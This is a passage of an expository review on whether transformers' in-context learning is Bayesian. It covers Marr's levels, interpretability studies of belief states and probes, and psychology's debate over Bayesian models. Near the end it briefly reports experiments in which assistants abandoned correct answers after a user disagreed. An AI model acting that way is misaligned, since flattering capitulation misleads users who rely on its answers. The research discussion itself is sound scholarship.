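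## Whether the account constrains a model's internal mechanism

The neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels: what a system computes and why, the procedure and representations it uses, and the hardware that carries the procedure out. This distinction helps separate what the Bayesian account implies about a network's internal workings from what it leaves open. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which adds prices, perhaps digit by digit with carrying, and whose parts may be gears or transistors. We can know that it adds correctly without knowing whether it works in decimal or binary.

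The claims about the optimum and behaviour belong to Marr's first, computational level, since they concern only which forecast follows which prompt. The claim about mechanism belongs to his second, algorithmic level. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* describes its central claim as one "about the input-output function the transformer computes", which places it at the first level.

### Several procedures, one forecast

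In the two-coin example, at least three procedures give the exact Bayesian forecast:

- **Keep the posterior.** Double the odds on the heads-heavy coin after each head, halve them after each tail, and average the two coins' forecasts.
- **Keep the surplus.** Store only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. The forecast of heads is (2^(d+1) + 1) / (3 × (2^d + 1)). After HHHT, d is 2 and the forecast is 9/15, or 0.6.
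- **Look up the answer.** Store a forecast for every possible prompt.

The first two procedures are closely related, because each value of d corresponds to exactly one posterior probability, 2^d / (2^d + 1). But they would look different to someone examining a network's activations. Raising d from 0 to 2 moves the posterior from 0.50 to 0.80, while raising d from 6 to 8 moves it only from 0.985 to 0.996. A method that looks for linear relationships could therefore find the surplus and miss the posterior.

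All accurate procedures must preserve certain information. A network computes its forecast from its internal state, so two prompts that require different forecasts cannot leave it in the same state. A summary of the data is a sufficient statistic if, once we know it, the rest of the data adds no information about the latent task. For the two coins, d is sufficient. It is not sufficient when every bias is equally likely, because HH and HHHT both have a surplus of 2 but require forecasts of 0.75 and 0.67. A network therefore has to retain the number of flips if it was trained on all biases, but not if it was trained on the two coins.

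The training prior constrains what information a network carries internally, but not the procedure it uses or the format of that information. The constraint is weaker for networks that are only approximately Bayesian. A network that did not use the first flip would forecast 0.50 for the second instead of 0.56 or 0.44, which would raise its average log loss by only 0.006.

### Different networks with the same forecasts

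Real networks also reach the same forecasts in different ways. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* compares four architectures on three tasks:

- **New mapping.** Each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols. The network sees some inputs with their outputs and forecasts the output for another input. After five pairs, 15 outputs remain, each with probability 1/15.
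- **Hidden states.** Each sequence opens with a description of a new hidden Markov model with five states, and the network has to follow the process from its visible symbols.
- **Recall.** The network reads 16 pairs of cues and targets, then has to give the target for a cue.

For the first two tasks, the error in the table is the average difference in entropy between the network's forecast and the Bayesian forecast. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, but for its main transformers the paper also reports KL divergences between the full forecasts, which are below 0.001 (in natural logarithms).

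| Network | New mapping, error in bits | Hidden states, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| No attention or memory | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

Three of the networks are almost exactly Bayesian on the mappings. The set of outputs already used is a sufficient statistic, but a transformer can attend to the earlier pairs at any point, while an LSTM has to keep a record in a fixed-size memory.

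LSTMs outperformed transformers on GINC, so the LSTM's failure with hidden states does not mean that LSTMs cannot handle hidden Markov models. GINC drew every document from the same five hidden Markov models, whereas here the network had to read a new one at the start of each sequence. The paper limits its conclusions about architectures to its own training procedure.

Procedures that agree on prompts like those in training can diverge on others, so tests on the training distribution alone can miss the difference. The same team trained a transformer with no attention in its top two layers. On sequences of 20 observations, the training length, this network and the complete one both had errors below 0.002 bits. At 50 observations, the complete network's error was 0.029 bits and the other's was 1.79 bits.

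Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) examined the procedure a model uses to make its predictions in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from random Markov chains. Each sequence came from a new chain, usually with two or three symbols. As in the earlier Markov chain example, counting what followed previous occurrences of the current symbol is enough for a near-optimal forecast of the next one.

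The attention patterns suggest how the trained networks collect these counts. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and records that symbol. In the second layer, the current position attends to every symbol that followed an earlier copy of the current symbol. If the current symbol is A and earlier As were followed by B, B and C, the second layer gathers two Bs and one C.

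The two-layer networks came close to the Bayesian loss, but one-layer networks did not. Before the two-layer networks learned this circuit, they for a time made predictions from the overall frequency of each symbol.

The latent task here is the whole table of transition probabilities, yet the circuit does not need to assemble a posterior over that table. It gathers the counts for only one row, and does so afresh at each position. (Edelman and colleagues inferred this from attention patterns and outputs, without altering the circuit to see what would happen.)

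Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found an even simpler method in a one-layer transformer trained on a single three-state hidden Markov model. The network relied on a few recent tokens, whereas an exact Bayesian predictor would use the entire past. Its output weights almost matched those of the best linear rule for the last eight tokens.

### Belief states

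Some information doesn't help predict the next symbol but helps predict later ones. Suppose a source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. A recurrent network has to store the first bit because it has no other access to earlier input. A transformer can access the whole prompt at each step, so it is less clear that it has to store anything in advance.

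In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found such information in transformers trained on hidden Markov models. The residual stream is the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. A belief state is the posterior over the Markov model's hidden states, given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The belief-state geometry is the arrangement of all the belief states that prompts can produce.

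For a three-state process called Mess3, this arrangement is a fractal. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the belief for each prompt from the 64 numbers in the last layer's residual stream, and the predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the prompts.

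*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mess3's beliefs and next-token forecasts are linear functions of each other, so no linear method can tell which of them a network represents. The source that emits two random bits and then compares them is more informative, because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between the forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31). The network kept distinctions that the next forecast didn't require, although this geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers.

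A network can predict accurately without using this format. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Trained networks do represent them linearly, but this is an empirical finding that could not have been deduced from their accuracy.

The claim about mechanism also requires beliefs about the latent task, but each of these networks trained on a single process, so only the current state of that process was uncertain. Balcells and colleagues came closer to testing this by giving six open-weight language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. The language models had to infer both the process and its current state. After 15,000 letters, when the forecasts had stopped improving, linear regression recovered beliefs about the current state with a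 peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Regressions fitted to the first 5,000 letters recovered these beliefs less accurately near the start of the string. Neither analysis tested whether the language models also represented a posterior over possible processes.

### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A probe is a formula, usually linear, that reads some quantity off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations so that the probe reads a different belief, then check whether the network's prediction changes as Bayes' rule requires.

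In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network to compare probes fitted by ordinary regression and by ridge regression with a third method, which searches directly for activations that control the forecast. Both columns give squared errors.

| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the forecast after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
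| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that read beliefs best was useless for changing forecasts. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + penalty),

where ordinary regression has no penalty. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the belief, while another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the probe depends mostly on the direction that hardly moves. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

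The objection that decodable information may go unused is therefore correct about the best-fitting probe, but the same network also contains a representation that controls its forecasts roughly as a belief should. However, Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output. Because a belief in Mess3 is equivalent to a next-token forecast, they may have been editing the forecast itself. The experiment therefore does not show that the network carries a belief forward and updates it.

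*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports an intervention on transformers trained on the behaviour of interacting agents. The experimenters fully or partially replaced the network's representation of its belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, then compared the new forecast with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the altered beliefs. They conclude that the network has learned how forecasts depend on beliefs, rather than just memorising the answers.

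Experiments on language models provide similar evidence. Balcells and colleagues altered the part of the activations where they had found the beliefs. Their main interventions left the forecasts about as good as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made them much worse. These results are more convincing than the R² values, because the team had fitted its probes by ordinary regression.

But the models' forecasts didn't use all the information in their activations. For most combinations of model and process, a separately trained readout of those activations gave better forecasts than the model's own output. For the typical process in each family, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were only about as accurate as those from a rule based on the last three to five letters, though the probes could recover beliefs that depend on a longer history.

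Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 12 language models and 75 settings of a hidden Markov model. No single algorithm they tried matched the models' forecasts in every setting. They found internal representations that affected the forecasts, but they also found that later layers bypassed relevant information in earlier layers.

### Forcing a network to infer the task

If good predictions depended on inferring the latent task, a network designed to infer it should have an advantage. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino et al., 2024) tested this on regression, classification and reasoning tasks. An ordinary transformer can attend directly to every example, so it can answer a new question by comparing it with similar examples. In the paper's modified version, one part of the network compressed the examples into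 a short list of numbers, and another part answered using only that list and the question.

Both designs did well on data like those in training, and the ordinary one was slightly better. The modified design had no general advantage on unfamiliar data either. In the regression tasks, both did much worse when the new inputs were three times as spread out as in training.

The compressed list usually contained the latent task, which a linear probe could recover accurately in most settings. Rewarding the network for making the task easier to recover brought almost no improvement. The network had failed to learn how to use it. When Mittal and colleagues built in the correct formula for computing the answer from the latent task, performance on unfamiliar data improved greatly in most of the tasks they tested this way.

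The researchers also searched both designs for something they could alter to make the network answer as if it had inferred a different task. They found it in the design with the compressed list but not in the ordinary transformer. The search could have missed a representation spread over many layers and positions, so the ordinary transformer may still have one. But it predicted at least as well as the network with an identifiable task variable, so good predictions are poor evidence that such a variable exists.

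The compressed list doesn't have to be a posterior either. In linear regression with squared error, the posterior mean is enough to make the best prediction, so the network can discard the uncertainty around it.

### One task, two mechanisms

A single Bayesian formula can also describe behaviour that a network produces through separate mechanisms. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, each prompt interleaves segments from the paths of several moving points. Each point moves according to its own fixed matrix, and a label at the start of each segment identifies the point. When a point returns, the network has to continue that point's path from where it left off. An ideal predictor would use both the label and the positions that follow it.

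The trained transformer used the label for its first prediction and mostly relied on the observed positions after that. When the experimenters swapped the label for that of another point in the prompt, the first prediction became much worse but the later ones hardly changed. In another test, all the points passed through the same position at the moment of return, so only the label showed which one had come back. With two points, the squared error of the second prediction rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, although the label still identified the right point.

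The team then removed connections from a network until only those needed for each prediction were left:

| Connections kept | Error of first prediction | Error of second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 200, chosen for the first prediction | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 40, chosen for the second prediction | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two small circuits shared no connections. This analysis used only one arrangement of segments, so the circuits may overlap in others.

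The language model OLMo-2 7B showed a similar division during training. When prompts marked English words and their Spanish translations with the meaningless labels "X" and "Y", the model abruptly became able to produce the first token of a translation after about 50,000 training steps. Its ability to produce the second token developed earlier and more gradually. With the labels "English" and "Spanish", the gap between the two tokens disappeared.

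### Findings that would contradict the claim about mechanism

The claim about mechanism is that a network represents something that works as a posterior over tasks and updates it. We can test both parts by changing a stored quantity and then letting the network read another token. In the table, four procedures have read HHHT. Without edits, all of them forecast heads with probability 0.60, and 0.63 after one more head. We then edit what each has stored.

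| Procedure | Edit | Forecast after the edit | Forecast after one more head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the posterior | Change 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Keeps the surplus | Change 2 to −2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Recounts the flips at each position | Change the current surplus from 2 to −2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Looks up the answer | Change the entry for HHHT to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The first two procedures fit the claim about mechanism, because the edited quantity affects the present forecast and then serves as the starting point for the next update. The other two contradict it, although their ordinary forecasts are indistinguishable from those of the first two. Intervening and then checking only the next forecast, as in the Mess3 experiment, would not distinguish them either. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter test for hidden Markov models, in which internal states must have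 the expected effect on forecasts and also follow one another correctly on new sequences.

Two other findings would count against the claim about mechanism but not the claim about behaviour. The first is that a quantity tracks the posterior closely but changing it has no effect on the model's forecasts, provided that a thorough search finds no other quantity that affects them. The second is that the model uses separate circuits for different questions about the same task, with no shared quantity that affects all the answers. The recall experiment is a partial example, though its network did not behave in a fully Bayesian way.

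The circuit that Edelman and colleagues describe probably works like the procedure that recounts the flips. If someone altered the counts it gathered at one position, it would still gather new counts from the unaltered prompt at the next. The circuit's forecasts are nearly Bayesian, but it doesn't produce them by updating a stored posterior.

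## The same dispute in cognitive science

Psychologists had already argued about whether a Bayesian model that predicts behaviour also explains it. By 2011 many were using such models for perception, language and reasoning, and some had concluded that people are close to optimal. Critics replied that the models left out how the mind works, and that modellers chose priors and likelihoods to fit their data and selectively reported tasks and models.

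### Explaining behaviour without a mechanism

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticise purely rational models for leaving out mechanism. They compare these models with behaviourism, which explained behaviour by stimuli and rewards and set aside the mental processes in between. A purely rational model also omits those processes, because it derives the best response from the environment alone. Jones and Love call Bayesian inference itself "conceptually trivial". They argue that the strong assumptions are in the set of hypotheses and the methods of approximation, and that modellers rarely make clear which of these they intend as claims about the mind.

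In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) replied that no one holds the view being criticized, though the criticism would be a necessary corrective if someone did. They said Bayesian cognitive scientists care a great deal about algorithms, representations and neural circuits, and do compare rival models.

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) add that a theory can explain something without describing a mechanism. Aerodynamics helps explain how birds fly, although it leaves out muscle and bone. A biologist's model of the wing does not compete with it, because they explain different aspects of flight. They say most Bayesian models belong to Marr's computational level and are not direct claims about mental processes.

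They also argue that such a model can help researchers find a mechanism, and that the mechanism need not look Bayesian. In one example, people store past cases and weight each one by its similarity to the present case. Suppose someone remembers ten coins from the two-coin world, five heads-heavy and five tails-heavy. After HHHT, each heads-heavy memory gets four times the weight of a tails-heavy one, so the weighted forecast is 0.6, which is the Bayesian answer. With six heads-heavy memories and four tails-heavy ones, it would be 0.62. The number of remembered coins of each kind serves as the prior, although the person has not stored it as a probability.

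In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, their response to the commentaries, Jones and Love (2011) point out that some defenders contradict themselves by saying that all Bayesian models are grounded in mechanism but that we should judge them only at the computational level. The objection is fair. The memory example shows that a familiar psychological process could produce Bayesian forecasts, but we would need separate evidence that people use that process.

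### Priors that fit the data

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, argue that modellers can adjust priors, likelihoods and goals until almost any behaviour looks optimal. One of their cases concerns an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. Yair Weiss and colleagues explained it in 2002 with a prior that favours slow speeds. In the simplest version, the prior and the noise are both normal and the prior is centred on zero, so

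perceived speed = measured speed × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance).

Suppose the measured speed is 10 degrees per second and the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10. In clear conditions, where the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the perceived speed is 9.2. If fog raises the noise to 10, the perceived speed falls to 5.0. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior.

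Later experiments found that people often overestimate faster speeds at low contrast. The formula above cannot produce this result, because it only lowers the measured speed. Two defenders of the model replied that a prior that rises again at high speeds could fit such data. Bowers and Davis object that the defenders gave no reason for this prior except the fit. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on Jones and Love, describes the broader habit of calling human judgments rational once the data are known.

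Griffiths and colleagues reply by distinguishing a model from a framework. A model makes specific assumptions and can be false. Scientists build models within a framework, such as evolution by natural selection, and keep the framework as long as it is productive. On this view, the model with only a slow-speed prior failed at high speeds, but the Bayesian framework survived. That seems right, but then the model's success with slow objects is not much evidence for the framework either.

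They also argue that rival theories have just as many free choices, but that these are harder to see. Some neural network models of reading make a word's starting activation proportional to the logarithm of its frequency, because that fits the data. A Bayesian model called the Bayesian reader derives a similar effect from the word's prior probability. Bowers and Davis, however, use the same model as an example of flexibility. Its creator suggested that the prior could also include the age at which people learn a word, and later versions changed how the model codes letters in order to fit new results. Stating the model's assumptions openly did not prevent these adjustments, but it made them easy for critics to list.

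The best answer to the charge is to measure the prior separately. Griffiths and colleagues describe a prediction that makes this possible. Information passed from person to person should come to match people's priors. Suppose that everyone in a chain initially gives the heads-heavy coin a probability of 0.8. Each person sees one flip, guesses the coin by sampling from the posterior, and flips the guessed coin for the next person. The next person guesses heads-heavy 81% of the time after a heads-heavy guess and 74% of the time after a tails-heavy one. Over a long chain, the share of heads-heavy guesses settles at the prior of 80%, whatever the first flip was.

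Psychologists have used this method to estimate people's priors. It assumes that people sample from their posteriors, and recovering a transformer's prior from its long continuations also requires an assumption about the learner. But once researchers have estimated a prior in one experiment, they can no longer adjust it to fit another.

### Dropping the claim of optimality

Griffiths and colleagues deny that Bayesian modellers usually aim to show that people are optimal. They say modellers compare behaviour with an optimal solution because a match may explain why people behave as they do. Bowers and Davis (2012) reply that, in practice, modellers also treat a successful model as evidence that people are optimal. Frank (2013), a Bayesian modeller, reports that attitudes in the field vary. He notes that many authors consider claims of optimality unfalsifiable because modellers rarely specify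 the problem and the model's assumptions independently.

Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, use Bayesian models without claiming that people reason optimally. They distinguish a normative model, which sets a standard of optimal behaviour, from a descriptive one, which uses priors and likelihoods only to state a psychological theory precisely. To explain how people guess the length of a poem, for instance, a normative model might take its prior from a collection of real poems, while a descriptive model could take its prior from the lengths people expect, as inferred from their answers, even if those expectations are wrong.

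This makes the free prior a quantity to estimate rather than a weakness of the theory. But a good fit no longer shows that people have learned the statistics of the world, or why they hold their beliefs. The theory can still be tested by checking whether the prior inferred from some answers predicts others. Researchers who attribute a language model's errors with coin flips to a miscalibrated prior are using a descriptive model in this sense, and they need the same test.

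### Choosing tasks and models

In *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) examine the choice of tasks. In one study, a model that combined Newtonian physics with small errors in perceived position closely predicted people's judgments of whether towers of blocks would fall. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same physics, and it predicted that people would always be right for a wide range of beams. But children and many adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

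A simple beam shows why perceptual error can't explain this. It has three weights at distance 1 on the left and two at distance 3 on the right. The turning effects are 3 and 6, so the right side goes down. Someone who only counts weights gets this beam wrong every time, but if people misjudge each side's distance with a standard deviation of 0.2, the model gets it wrong only about once in 60,000 trials.

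Marcus and Davis worry that the literature reports successes like the towers more often than failures like the beams. They recommend studying a single domain in depth, including the tasks people do badly on.

Marcus and Davis also object to the choice of model. In a 2006 study, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum told people which line of a poem was a friend's favourite and asked how long the poem was. Their model took poem lengths from an online collection and assumed that every line was equally likely to be the favourite. If 10% of poems had 5 lines, 50% had 14 and 40% had 30, and the favourite was line 5, the median of the model's posterior would be 14 lines. But Marcus and Davis found that people's favourites are generally first or last lines. If favourites were always first or last lines, line 5 would have to be the last line of a five-line poem, and the best answer would be 5.

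So the likelihood depends on how the question came to be asked, as it did when Ozelim and Zenil selected outputs that were improbable under their own prior.

Marcus and Davis also question a study in which listeners saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and bet on which one a speaker meant by "blue". In the study's model, listeners expect speakers to choose words in proportion to how specific they are. "Circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two, so a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time. According to an early draft by Marcus and Davis, the model predicts that listeners with $100 will bet $43 on the blue square and $57 on the blue circle. If listeners expected speakers always to use the most specific word, "blue" could mean only the blue square, and they should bet everything on it. The published model fitted the data well, but this alternative,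 which follows the standard rule of decision theory, would have fitted badly.

Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), who included researchers behind the tower, prediction and word-choice studies, defended the work in *Relevant and Robust*. The proportional rule is also less arbitrary than it looks. According to Griffiths and colleagues, it has a long history in the study of choice, and people would follow it if they acted on a single sample from their posterior, which can be sensible when a mistake matters less than the time and effort of further thought. In the 2006 study, the priors came from real-world data, and the model predicted the answers to seven of nine questions very accurately, which would be hard to achieve just by choosing a convenient collection of poems.

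The balance-beam results refute the claim that people apply Newtonian physics in every task with only perceptual errors, but they do not provide another explanation for its success with towers. Perhaps people imagine a tower falling but apply a learned rule to a beam. A theory of intuitive physics would then have to explain when people do each.

### How transformers differ from minds

These charges carry different weight for transformers, because researchers know and control more about a network than about a person.

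| | People | Transformers trained on artificial data | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Inferred or assumed | Chosen by the researchers | Log loss in pretraining, then often others |
| Task prior | Sometimes measured, often assumed | Known and easy to change | Unknown |
| Internal states | Partly observable | Open to inspection and editing | Open to inspection and editing if the weights are available |

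The objective matters because different objectives can make different behaviour optimal. Bowers and Davis discuss football goalkeepers, who usually jump before a penalty kick although they would save more goals by waiting to see where the ball goes. One group of researchers argued that jumping is optimal because goalkeepers also want to avoid feeling that they did nothing. The explanation is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, the same researchers could have said that they were minimising goals conceded. Researchers can't choose the objective in this way for a transformer trained only on log loss. They regain some of that freedom when developers further train a language model on rewards for whole answers.

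The objection that modelers can choose priors to fit the results is much weaker for networks trained on artificial data, because researchers can change the prior and check the effect, as Feder and Urbanke did with coins. Researchers can't control how fast objects move in the world where a person grows up, though Bowers and Davis cite evidence that people's priors can change quickly with experience.

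Knowing the training prior still leaves a theorist some freedom in choosing a prior. Networks trained on many regression tasks followed the generalizing prior instead of the training prior, and the theory that tries to predict this switch uses a simplicity preference fitted to data. The criticism applies in full to language models. A theorist who gives each model size its own prior to explain the effects of reversed labels is doing what defenders of the speed model did when they added a rise at high speeds to its prior.

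Neglecting mechanism is harder to excuse in transformers than in people, because researchers can look inside a network for the posterior it is said to keep and try to edit it. Psychologists can rarely do anything comparable with a person's beliefs. The comparison with aerodynamics still justifies ignoring mechanism when a claim is only about predictions.

The criticism that tasks are chosen selectively applies almost unchanged to transformers, because researchers choose tasks on which the exact Bayesian answer is easy to compute. Even among those tasks, results differ as sharply as they did between towers and beams. Transformers handled new one-to-one mappings almost exactly as a Bayesian would, but made no apparent progress on bit strings whose label depended on two hidden positions. The in-depth study that Marcus and Davis recommend is easier with networks, however. For example, Raventós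 and colleagues varied only the number of training tasks.

### Training a model instead of writing a prior

Psychologists have since started to use neural networks as Bayesian models of people. In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers train a network on many learning problems and let it acquire its expectations from them, rather than write down a prior.

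In their example, a biologist has found three members of a new insect species, which are 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose that species have average lengths distributed normally around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate of the average weights the prior and the data by their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

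(10/9 + 43/4) / (1/9 + 3/4) = 13.8 cm,

where 43 is the sum of the three lengths. The forecast for the next insect has a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm. A recurrent network trained to predict lengths across many species could learn to make nearly the same forecast without anyone giving it this formula. The guarantee is the claim about the optimum, which Binz and colleagues trace to a theorem of 1975.

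Binz and colleagues argue that meta-learning works even when exact inference is intractable, or when nobody can write down the likelihood. Researchers can also limit the size of the network to represent limited mental resources, or build findings from neuroscience into its architecture. This partly answers the criticism about mechanism, because the model now contains a process that can be wrong. But Binz and colleagues also suggest that a meta-learned model can capture any behaviour that a Bayesian model can. If so, it has much of the flexibility that worried Bowers and Davis.

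In *Challenges of meta-learning and rational analysis in large worlds*, Calderan and Visalli (2024) compare a modeller's decisions about training with the choice of a Bayesian prior. In the insect example, raising the average of the training species from 10 cm to 20 cm changes the best forecast after the same three insects from 13.8 cm to 15.1 cm. A modeller who chooses the training species to match people's answers has therefore fitted the prior indirectly.

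Calderan and Visalli also doubt that rational solutions have any special justification in large worlds, meaning problems too open-ended for anyone to list all the possibilities. The same doubt applies to language models, which people use for much besides predicting text like the training data. But language models have the advantage that no psychologist chose their training text to fit a theory of in-context learning. Researchers could keep that advantage and make the prior easier to study by training networks on measured samples of people's experience.

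### What successful updating leaves open

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, asks what remains unexplained when a learner updates its probabilities correctly. Wu starts from David Hume's account of how people come to judge that one event causes another. On Wu's reading, such a judgment requires an experience that supplies the idea of causation, an ability to group cases by the relevant similarity, and belief, as opposed to merely entertaining a thought. Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of hypotheses that a learner already has, so it can't provide any of these by itself.

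One of Wu's simplest arguments applies directly to the claim about mechanism. Suppose a hidden rule either copies a bit or flips it, with equal probability. A single example in which 1 becomes 0 shows that the rule flips. Two systems update correctly on this example, and both report a probability of 1 for flipping. When asked to apply the rule to 0, system A uses that probability and answers 1, while system B does not use it and answers 0. Only A can do the task, even though the two systems' reported posteriors agree after every example.

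Something like system B occurs in practice. Balcells and colleagues found that language models did not use all the relevant information in their activations when making their own forecasts. Wu also describes models that learn a fact in the order "name, description" and then often fail when asked for the name from the description. Such a failure shows only that the model did not use the information for that question, and the information may still be there.

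Wu also argues that if an experimenter writes the correct rule into a system's memory, success shows that the system can apply the rule, but not that it could have learned it from an example. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues have the same limit. Their prompts stated a prior, so the results don't show that pretraining gave the models a suitable prior of their own.

Wu also distinguishes predicting text from knowing about the world. If 5% of sheep are black, and writers mention the colour of half of the black sheep but only 1% of the white ones, then 72% of the sheep whose colour appears in print are black. An ideal predictor of this text would correctly give black a 72% chance when a sheep's colour is mentioned, but that figure would be a very poor estimate of the share of all sheep that are black. Wu cites a study in which text-only models' expectations about the colours of objects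 followed the frequencies in text more closely than they followed human judgments.

A correct answer also doesn't show that an assistant has a settled belief. Wu cites experiments in which assistants abandoned correct answers after a user disagreed. The change might reflect new evidence, a different role in the conversation or a weak commitment to the original answer, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

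Wu accepts that transformers can approximate Bayesian prediction closely in controlled tasks. Wu's requirements go well beyond what most accounts of in-context learning are meant to explain, and the Humean one is contestable. Hume thought that the idea of necessity comes from feeling the mind pass by habit from a cause to its usual effect. Philosophers who hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning can reject this requirement, and Wu leaves open whether a language model feels anything. Wu's arguments about use and acquisition do not depend on Hume's view.

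Researchers can also study where a learner's hypotheses come from more easily in transformers than in children, because they can save copies of a network throughout training. For example, the networks Edelman and colleagues studied learned to count what followed each symbol only partway through training. That change took place in the weights, so updating on a prompt cannot explain it.
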